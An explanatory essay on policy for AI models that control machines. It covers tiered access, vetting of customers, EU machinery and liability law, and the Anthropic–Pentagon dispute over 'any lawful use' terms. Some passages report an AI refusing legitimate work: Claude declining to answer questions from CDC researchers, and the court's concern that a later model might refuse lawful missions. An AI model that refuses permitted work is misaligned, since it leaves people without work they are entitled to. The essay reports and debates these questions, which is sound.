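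Toh and Jain (2026), of the SAFE AI Foundation, propose three tiers of access based on purpose and consequences in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. People could use the learning tier anonymously. The research and development tier would require registration and records of use. The tier for the most capable systems would admit only vetted organisations and log their use. National AI safety institutes or a standards body would run the scheme, rather than the providers. Each system would be rated on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record, and the highest rating would set its tier. Toh and Jain argue that a provider can monitor, slow or cut off a user only while it hosts the model, and that this control matters more as the possible harm grows.

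Their list of fields that call for a higher tier includes aviation, defence and the control of critical infrastructure, so their proposal is the closest published one to a scheme for hardware. It would put the warehouse cart in the top tier because the cart operates autonomously. Read literally, it would also put the hobbyist's sprinkler there if it ran unsupervised all summer. The autonomy scale measures how much a system does unsupervised, but not how badly it could hurt someone. A version for machines would need something like Anthropic's list of dangerous physical actions.

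An obvious criticism of structured access is that it concentrates the power to approve uses in companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. Shevlane answers that governments can set the terms, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Shevlane also doubts that open access spreads power as widely as its supporters hope, because it gives each person the freedom to use a tool but no say in how others use it. Anthropic's top cyber tier already gives a government a part in approval decisions, though only for a small number of teams.

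### What a programme for machines would have to check

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists such a programme, and Anthropic sets conditions for physical actions without requiring anyone to apply first. The closest examples are the limited access to Google's on-device robotics model and to Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, but both are early releases of new products.

Suppose a roofing firm asked for permission to let Claude fly its camera drone. The provider could easily confirm the firm's identity from a business registration, and a pilot's licence would be some evidence that the supervisor is qualified. Checking the drone would be harder. The provider would need to know how fast and how high the flight controller lets it fly regardless of the model's commands, what it does when the connection drops, and whether it can carry anything besides a camera. The firm could send test footage and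 a copy of the settings, but it could change the settings the next day or swap the camera for something else.

Anthropic faces less of this problem in cybersecurity, because many of its conditions concern the customer's account. Its console can show whether access keys expire on time, and a workspace that doesn't meet the requirements stays inactive. For background checks and company-controlled devices, Anthropic has to take the organisation's word, as it would for the drone's speed limit. A hardware programme would have to either trust customers on nearly everything that matters or send someone to check, as an aviation inspector or an insurer might. Toh and Jain's independent evaluation body could do that in principle, although they designed it to assess AI systems, not physical equipment.

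Advance approval also works only if the provider blocks unapproved use. Security testers apply to Anthropic because a classifier is already blocking their work. Nothing blocks an ordinary request to turn a motor, so a builder with bad intentions could simply not apply. A provider could block all requests that seem to come from machines until the customer registers, but then the hobbyist would need approval to water her tomatoes, and a builder who gave the functions bland names might still get through. Restricting a particular product, as Google does with its on-device model, would be simpler, but it would leave general-purpose models unrestricted, and one of those was enough for the sentry gun.

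Build-time help weakens the case further, since withdrawing approval would not stop a control program that Claude had already written.

### When the stated purpose is false

Even a programme that solved these problems would depend on applicants telling the truth. A case that Anthropic uncovered in May 2026 shows how they might not. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but the work was linked to a military research institute. Anthropic banned the accounts, and the operator later came back under new identities.

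The misleading description was in a grant application rather than an access form, but someone willing to mislead a funder would presumably mislead a provider too. A classifier reading the request, rather than any check on the customer, first stopped the work.

Supporters of approval can accept all this and still want the form, because a declared purpose gives the provider something to compare later behaviour with. In Shevlane's example, a developer gets approval for a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions, and the provider can notice if the prompts start to range more widely. Similarly, it would look odd if a roofing firm began asking how to release a load in flight. The comparison helps much less when the undeclared use needs the same commands as the declared one.

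A false declaration also gives the provider a simpler reason to act. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* limits customers to the activities described in their approved application and has them make formal representations and warranties, which are promises with legal force. OpenAI can then end access because the customer did something else, without having to prove that the research was dangerous. This would help with a machine like the gun that fired blanks, which Google's rules do not clearly forbid. If its builder had won approval for a camera mount, the provider could end access because the builder had mounted a rifle instead.

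Toh and Jain also specify that a harmless declared purpose can never lower the tier that a system's capability demands. This works for a model, whose abilities an evaluator can test, but it works badly for hardware, because the same model may aim a sprinkler or a gun and the evaluator has not seen the machine it controls. The evaluator then has to rely mostly on the declared purpose.

Checking documents does make lying slower. Anyone can open an account in minutes, while a year-old company, certified staff and a client reference take time to fake. That should deter an impulsive individual, and it might have slowed the Russian freelancers working on drone swarms. But a state-backed programme can set up a real company with real employees and a plausible purpose. The honest hobbyist has none of these documents, so an approval process strict enough to stop a lone attacker would probably turn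 her away too, unless, like Anthropic's lowest cyber tier, it accepted a photo ID and a description of the work.

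## The case for limits in the machine and duties on its operator

A provider that vets its customers has to judge a machine from a form, while the people who built it can inspect it directly. Supporters of a third view would therefore let anyone connect a model to a motor, put the safety limits in the equipment, and hold the maker and the operator responsible for what happens. Many industries already work this way. Steel mills, for example, are not expected to approve each crane that contains their steel.

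### What the model cannot know

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the setting in which it is used.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which an email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, and whoever asks a model to write the email doesn't have to show it that page. So a model could refuse every phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all. They find the same pattern in biology, where most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work.

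Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about missing context applies at least as well to motors, since someone building a gun mount need not mention the gun. They wrote mainly about deliberate misuse and thought the argument was weaker for most other failures. For machines, though, it is arguably stronger for accidents than for misuse, because the missing context includes things that nobody is hiding, such as a wet floor or a child who has wandered in.

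They conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners, for example, catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. The nearest equivalent in a machine is an independent safety limit, the kind of built-in bound on speed or force that Anthropic's policy requires.

Engineers want something similar for practical reasons. In Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI*, Rajesh Velegalati, a security analyst at Keysight Technologies, says the same prompt often gives different outputs, and wants enforced rules between the AI and the hardware while the machine runs, with a strong fallback for failures. David Garrett of the chip company Synaptics recalls a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger in 2022 because the child had not moved his hand in time. The robot needed some way to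 stop when there was a hand on the board, which a better grasp of chess would not have given it.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a May 2024 reply to the essay, argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded that models should refuse to produce some material, such as sexual images of children, because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it.

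They also see an advantage in models that stay on a company's servers. An analyst can study hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each alone, and can treat an attack that has already happened as evidence of intent. They doubt that a model can judge a single request, and have more faith in investigators who review the account afterwards. They would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

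### Resilience, and models that nobody can withdraw

Narayanan and Kapoor have since widened the argument with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announces a research organisation called STABL and describes the thinking behind it. They want a broad set of defences against AI's risks. Alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, is only one of these. They call resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected.

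Their reasoning rests partly on the forecast that highly capable models will remain widely available, so they look for protection beyond aligning models and trying to keep strong ones out of the wrong hands. They also want existing institutions to change, and criticise people who treat current rules and professions as fixed. Their example is the self-driving car, which they say is safer than a human driver but still meets resistance. Applied to hardware integrations, their view would favour better guards on machines, and inspectors who understand software, over either a locked API or a ban on new kinds of robot.

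The case for open-weights models leads to a similar conclusion from the builder's point of view. A farmer who runs a model on a computer in the barn needs no company's permission to connect it to a gate. The gate still opens when the internet is down, and the pictures from the barn stay in the barn. No provider can take the model away overnight, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026. Relying on a provider can also give it power over a competitor, since a small robot maker might have to ask permission from a company that is planning a robot of its own.

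Narayanan and Kapoor would test this case by asking how much risk a released model adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. In 2024, with a larger group, they judged the added risk low for finding software flaws automatically and substantial for sexual images made without consent. Models have improved a great deal since, so the method is more useful than the results. For a gun mount, the added risk would be whatever an offline model contributes beyond an ordinary aiming program. The sentry gun could turn and fire before it had a language model.

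The drawback of open weights is that nobody keeps the records an investigator would rely on, so far more depends on the law that governs the machine.

### How the AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to risk, puts duties on both the company that supplies a general-purpose model and the company that builds a system on it. Confusingly, it calls both "providers", one of a model and the other of a system. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that they can be different firms, with duties at both levels.

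The model's provider mostly owes information. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and supply documentation to the firms that build on the model. The list of what those firms must receive, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12*, includes the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into and its acceptable use policies. Nothing on the list requires the provider to find out what those firms are building. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) states that the documentation duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and that the Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026.

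Builders of "high-risk" systems have heavier duties, which include managing risks, keeping logs and making sure people can oversee the system. A system can be high-risk because the act lists its use, as it does for recruitment and critical infrastructure, or because it is part of a product whose safety an outside body has to check. The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for products such as medical devices and toys now start on 2 August 2028. The EU's reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

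The Omnibus also redefined a "safety component", the kind of part that can make a product's AI high-risk. An AI system that only adds convenience or automation does not count, unless its failure would endanger people. A model that automates the choice of which crate to lift would count if a wrong choice could crush somebody. If the robot's own controller stops every dangerous movement, the maker can argue that the model's failure endangers nobody. This gives makers a legal reason to put the limits outside the model.

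When a firm turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, it takes over the duties. The original supplier must then hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Google's terms, which keep its robotics models out of safety-critical work, look very much like such a statement. A separate rule requires a high-risk builder and its model supplier to agree in writing what information and help the builder will get. The Omnibus made breaches of both rules punishable by fines.

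None of this applies to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a contractor. A robot maker that sells the same system to an army and a supermarket still has to comply for the supermarket sale.

### Robots fall under machinery law

The AI Act's detailed duties will not apply directly to most robots, because the Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the act where only a few provisions apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to these changes, describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped. The Commission must write matching AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

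Robot makers may lose their right to help from model suppliers in the move. The Commission must carry over requirements on risk management, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, but these do not include the rules that oblige a model's supplier to help the builder. A toy maker could therefore have a firmer right to test access from its supplier than the maker of a robot that can break a person's arm. The Commission must keep protection "consistent" with the AI Act, so it may still close this gap.

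The Machinery Regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper. Before selling a machine, manufacturers must assess its dangers and remove them through design or guard against them. For six categories of product, an outside body must check the result, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function.

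A remote model that only decides the order of jobs would probably not need the outside check. A model that decides whether it is safe to move performs a safety function, but lawyers could argue at length about whether it evolves. Its provider replaces it every few months, but it learns nothing from the robot in between. The regulation also requires a machine with self-evolving control to stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. These requirements closely resemble Anthropic's rules, except that a public authority can inspect the machine and order it off the market.

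### Advice for factories and utilities

Machinery law mostly concerns manufacturers, but a water company that connects a model to pumps it already owns is the plant's operator and may do the integration itself. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the main official guidance on adding AI to the computers that run such plants, which engineers call operational technology. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it on 3 December 2025 with partners from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

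The guidance leaves the plant's owners and operators responsible for the risks. CISA and its partners name two in particular. The first is that a model of an industrial process can drift, or gradually stop matching the plant, perhaps because someone has replaced a pump. A dosing system trained on last summer's water could be wrong by winter, and only the people at the waterworks could tell. The second is that AI can lead to a safety process being bypassed. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* lists the guidance's four principles: understand the risks, consider the use case, set up governance, and build safety and security practices into the systems.

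This is advice rather than law, and operators may not be keeping up with it. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. This makes it harder to rely on operators, who know the plant far better than a provider does but may not understand how a language model fails.

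### Compensation after an injury

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, covers products that firms place on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. To get compensation, a claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that anyone was careless.

The directive treats software as a product, including AI software that runs in the cloud. If a machine needs an online service to perform one of its functions, that service can count as a component of the machine. Free and open-source software is exempt when developers supply it outside commercial activity, but a firm that builds it into a product it sells is still liable for that product.

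It also makes claims easier to prove. Many would otherwise fail because the injured person does not have the API logs. A court can order a company to disclose the evidence it holds, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, so a breach of the Machinery Regulation can help the injured person win. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

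### A lifting robot injures a worker

Suppose a firm starts selling a warehouse robot in the EU in spring 2027. A worker says where a crate should go, a model on a provider's servers turns the instruction into a series of lifts, and software in the robot moves the arm. One day the robot lowers a crate onto someone's foot.

| Who owed it | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|
| Model's provider | Robot maker | Documentation on the model's intended tasks and its usage policy, plus anything the contract promised |
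| Robot maker | Everyone near the robot | A machine that meets the safety requirements, after an assessment that allowed for the model's mistakes |
| Robot maker | Warehouse | Instructions for safe use |
| Warehouse | Its workers | Safe equipment, training and supervision, under workplace law |
| Robot maker | Injured worker | Compensation if the robot was defective, careless or not |

If the crate came down on the worker's foot because the robot had no sensor that could detect a person and no cap on how hard it pressed, the worker would have a strong case against the maker. The maker could not avoid liability by blaming the model, because it built a robot that obeyed the model without checking. If the maker used Claude, it probably broke Anthropic's rules too. Anthropic could close the account, but the rules are part of its agreement with the customer and would not entitle the worker to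 compensation.

Perhaps the warehouse had switched the sensor off to save time. The maker would argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory, and the worker would seek compensation mainly from the employer, through workplace law and accident insurance, which vary by country.

With an API, another possible cause is that the provider replaced the model the night before with a version that understood "put it down here" slightly differently. The maker would probably still be liable even though it had changed nothing, because it had chosen to make the service part of its product. The worker could also try to claim against the provider as the maker of a defective component, but that claim is much less certain. A court would have to decide whether a general-purpose model is defective because it misread a vague instruction, and the provider would point to its warnings that models make mistakes.

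If both companies are liable, the worker can recover the full amount from either, and the companies can argue afterwards about how to share it. A contract between them can settle who finally bears the loss, but it cannot reduce what the worker gets. A maker that had accepted Google's terms for its robotics models would be in a weak position, because it would have agreed to run its hardware at its own risk.

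So the maker pays in most versions of the example. Supporters of this view think that is right because the maker can fit a sensor for far less than a provider would spend trying to work out from text whether somebody's foot is in the way. Lawyers and economists call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the least cost avoider. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the same principle when they ask hosts to monitor for misuse, because a host can read an account's history cheaply. The principle supports holding the maker responsible for accidents and the provider at least partly responsible for deliberate harm.

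### Builders whom the law does not reach

Critics of this approach focus most on deliberate harm. The engineer behind the sentry gun sold nothing and had no workers or customers. The Machinery Regulation excludes weapons, and the AI Act puts no operator's duties on a private person who uses AI for purely personal purposes. Product liability compensates people only after an injury, and a claim against an individual without money recovers little. That leaves firearms and criminal law, which may not prohibit firing blanks at a wall from a legally owned rifle. Regulators have even less power over an armed group such as the cell in Yemen, and no inspector would have checked its rocket.

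Supporters reply that machinery law was never meant to stop rockets, just as food hygiene law was never meant to stop poisoners. Criminal investigations, export controls and other tools exist for that. Supporters can add that controls on the strongest models also miss many weapons. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes how Ukraine's military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on small computers that anyone tracking powerful AI chips would overlook.

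This reply is sound but incomplete, because it gives the law no way to reach the private builder who does use a hosted model. The provider may be the only outsider with any warning about that builder. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal that hosts monitor and report misuse would fill part of this gap, and it shows that a firm belief in the importance of context is compatible with some policing by the provider.

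Their advice to defend the places where attacks land is harder to apply to hardware than to email. A phishing message passes through servers whose owners want to block it, and one good filter protects millions of people. A drone flying towards a crowd passes through no such filter, so somebody has to pay for guards, barriers or anti-drone equipment separately at every place worth protecting.

In AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers move faster than institutions because they can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. They also accept that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience, partly because rules for AI companies are easier to justify than measures that involve the whole of society. They warn that governments that put off this work may be forced into restrictions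 on AI itself that are more costly and less effective.

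## The case for governments setting the limits on their own use

The EU's AI Act exempts military systems and its Machinery Regulation excludes weapons, so neither law limits what an army may connect to a language model. Supporters of a fourth view want governments to set those limits for their own armies. They argue that elected leaders answer to voters, courts and legislators for the use of force, while a software company answers mainly to its shareholders. They accept that a company can refuse to sell to the military, but think that if it does sell, it should not choose which lawful missions its product supports.

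The large providers used to avoid the question. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy listed "military and warfare" among the forbidden uses. OpenAI then deleted the phrase but kept its ban on developing or using weapons. It explained that some national security work fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

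US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in the same year. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 the Pentagon could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could neither see the Pentagon's prompts nor block them.

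At first, the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem. Its counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, however, it told Anthropic that Claude could go onto GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, only if the company accepted "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two limits.

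On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every vendor, ordering officials in a memo on AI strategy to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) gives the deadline as 180 days. Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks this instruction covers safeguards built into a model as well as contract terms.

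Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two restrictions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in autonomous weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that an analyst using Claude might collect more about Americans than intended. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

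Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would either label the company a supply chain risk or get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The threats seem inconsistent because they imply that Claude is both dangerous and indispensable.

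Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and forbade anyone who does business with the military to do any business with Anthropic, which would have stopped a boot manufacturer with an army contract from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

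Michael justified the label in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He complained that Anthropic's terms went beyond the law, that the company wanted to approve military operations, that it was negotiating through the press, and that an executive had questioned the use of Claude during an operation. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on contract language.

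The military kept using Claude throughout. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets in the US campaign against Iran, through a system made by the defence contractor Palantir. Anthropic's restrictions therefore allowed work very close to the use of force, as long as a person decided what to attack.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Both let the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a supply chain risk, but they define that risk differently, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

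| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A section of defence procurement law that Congress passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate what the government buys |
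| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, by two judges to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | An injunction blocks this designation, Hegseth's boycott and several agencies' orders to stop using Claude | The Pentagon may keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems and contracts |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Lin was also unconvinced by the security argument. Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change it during an operation, but Anthropic had shown that it has no access to a model after handing it over. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged new version. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, but that the wider punishment was unlawful.

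The appeals court in Washington had already refused in April to suspend the label while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In its September ruling, the majority did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a later version would refuse work the Pentagon considered lawful and necessary.

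The majority's examples are fairly thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) mentions that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The other example was the executive's question about a military operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic didn't object to that use. However, the court asked only whether the Pentagon's judgment was reasonable, and it read unclear parts of the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law also requires malicious intent.

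National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that, after the ruling, a law usually associated with hostile or compromised suppliers may reach American companies whose terms conflict with what the government wants to do. Anthropic made a similar point on 13 October when it asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that supporters of the request included Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians.

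The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

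For now the Pentagon can remove Claude and order its contractors to remove it from their Pentagon work, though according to Mondaq, contractors have to act only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Other agencies may use Claude. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management. That list is longer than the two uses in the court record, so it is unclear whether the two sides still disagree about the same thing.

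### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's post about Anthropic. It had negotiated the deal in a few days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI has published only parts of the agreement. According to Tillipman, those parts allow any lawful use and refer to existing law and Pentagon policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

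Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about the same two uses, but their limits differed in who would interpret them. Anthropic wanted the contract to forbid the uses outright, so that it could object if the Pentagon violated the ban. OpenAI's limits depend on rules that the Pentagon interprets and applies, at least in the first instance.

After a public backlash, OpenAI announced amendments on 2 March. The Pentagon agreed not to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans, and said that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement. Tillipman sees a gap in the word "intentionally". If an analyst asked a model to map a foreign smuggling network and the answer included details about dozens of Americans, the Pentagon could say it had not intended to watch them.

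OpenAI relies more on its technical controls, which include running the model only in the cloud and keeping its own classifiers in place. Tillipman agrees that these could do what contract language cannot, but doubts that they are compatible with Hegseth's order to avoid models with vendor constraints. Altman told OpenAI's staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions" and hoped that better models would persuade the government to tolerate the controls.

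In later principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI accepts much of the government's case. It argues that accountable democratic institutions, rather than a small group of private actors, should decide how governments use AI. It still lists uses it will not support, including mass domestic surveillance and the use of force without "appropriate human judgment". That judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", but people have to make informed decisions about the conditions of use, such as the type of target, the area and the length of time. OpenAI allows some work on targeting, with closer scrutiny the nearer the system comes to the use of force.

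Google reportedly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026. It is harder to compare with OpenAI's because outsiders know about it only from press reports.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon policy that matters most for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a human to approve every attack, although people often assume it does. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it permits such weapons under certain conditions.

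Most of the conditions apply before anyone uses the weapon. Developers have to test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further instructions. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the military fields them. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the three officials who must approve development.

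Some weapons are exempt from the senior review. These include systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, since an attack may come too fast for a person to approve each shot. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need.

Suppose a commander wants to send a group of small drones to destroy tanks in one valley during one hour, and the drones will choose which tanks to hit. A remote language model would more likely plan the mission than steer the drones. The drones would count as an autonomous weapon, and the directive would permit them if they passed the tests and reviews. OpenAI's principles could permit them too, since the commander has chosen the type of target, the place and the time. Anthropic's restriction would apparently rule out using Claude, however carefully the commander had set these limits.

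The directive is departmental policy, so Pentagon leaders can rewrite it without asking Congress. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", which would protect the company against a later rewrite. Tillipman points out that outsiders can't check how this works without the contract's full text.

Even a clear requirement for human judgment may achieve little if the human is overwhelmed. OpenAI warns that reviewers may defer to a system's output, lack the time to assess it or fail to understand what the system is doing. An officer who approves 200 proposed targets in an afternoon may exercise little judgment about each one.

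### The argument about the veto

The government's case rests partly on democratic legitimacy. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. If a vendor could use its terms to decide which lawful missions the military carries out, it would have a power that nobody gave it. The majority in Washington took much the same position, holding that the president and the secretary have to balance the risks.

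The other part of the case is operational. Steptoe reports that the Pentagon feared loss of life if a model refused to cooperate during a mission. Michael says that Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a crew under fire cannot wait for a software company to answer. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it keeps control over lawful uses.

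Anthropic replies that it never asked to run operations. In his public statement, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. On this account, the autonomous weapons restriction resembles the load limit on a crane. The maker knows from training and testing how its product fails, and it tells the buyer what the product is not fit to do. Few people would call Google's warning that its robotics models are unsuitable for safety-critical work a veto, and that warning has a similar purpose.

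This argument is good on weapons, where Anthropic's objection is mostly about reliability. But the Pentagon tests each new Claude model itself before using it, and it knows far more than Anthropic about how weapons behave in battle. The argument would weaken if a future model passed those tests. Anthropic restricts surveillance for a different reason. It worries that Claude would work well enough to do something the law ought to forbid, and a company has a weaker claim to decide what the law should forbid than to say what its product can do.

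Neither side's argument shows that the Pentagon had to punish Anthropic. A government that dislikes a vendor's terms can buy elsewhere, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon do so. The argument from legitimacy supports the Pentagon's right to refuse Claude, but it does much less to justify telling the boot manufacturer what software to buy. The injunction in California blocks that part of Hegseth's order.

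### Lawful according to whom

The government's position also assumes that existing law already sets the limits, which Tillipman doubts. No US statute requires a person to approve each attack, and most surveillance laws were written before software could combine millions of scattered records into a profile of one person. Where the law doesn't address a use, "any lawful use" permits whatever the government's lawyers conclude is lawful. The government and a vendor may agree today on what the Fourth Amendment's restrictions on searches require, but that agreement would end as soon as the government changed its interpretation.

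A vendor that objected would have few ways to enforce its terms. Under ordinary federal procurement rules, a contractor in a dispute usually has to keep working and ask for money later. Much of the reporting suggests the AI deals are "other transactions", agreements outside those rules in which a company has only the remedies it negotiated. If the model reaches the military through another contractor, as Claude did through Palantir, some of the terms may be in a contract the government never signed.

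The vendor could withdraw, but only after the use it objects to has happened, and even then it may not be able to. The Washington Post reported that commanders had come to depend so heavily on Claude that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

Contracts also bind only the companies that sign them. Altman predicted that at least one competitor, presumably Elon Musk's xAI, would tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want". If only Anthropic insists on a restriction, the military may use another company's model for the same work. Civilian agencies could soon raise the same problem, since the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has drafted a clause against AI systems that refuse work because of a vendor's policies.

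Tillipman therefore wants answers from Congress and the courts. Anyone who thinks elected officials should set the limits has good reason to agree because, unlike Hegseth's memo, a statute would come from a legislature after public debate. It would also apply to every vendor, and a later defence secretary could not revoke it. Until Congress passes one, the choice is between a company's limits and the Pentagon's own.

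The argument also applies only to accountable governments. Anthropic found weapons work in China, Russia and Yemen, and a provider that deferred to any authority claiming to act lawfully might have had to help some of the people behind it. Providers must therefore still judge which governments qualify. OpenAI puts the United States and its allies first, but concedes that some important allies do not fit neatly into a democratic framework, and says that strategic interests alone should not decide those cases.

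## What a provider can tell from the traffic it sees

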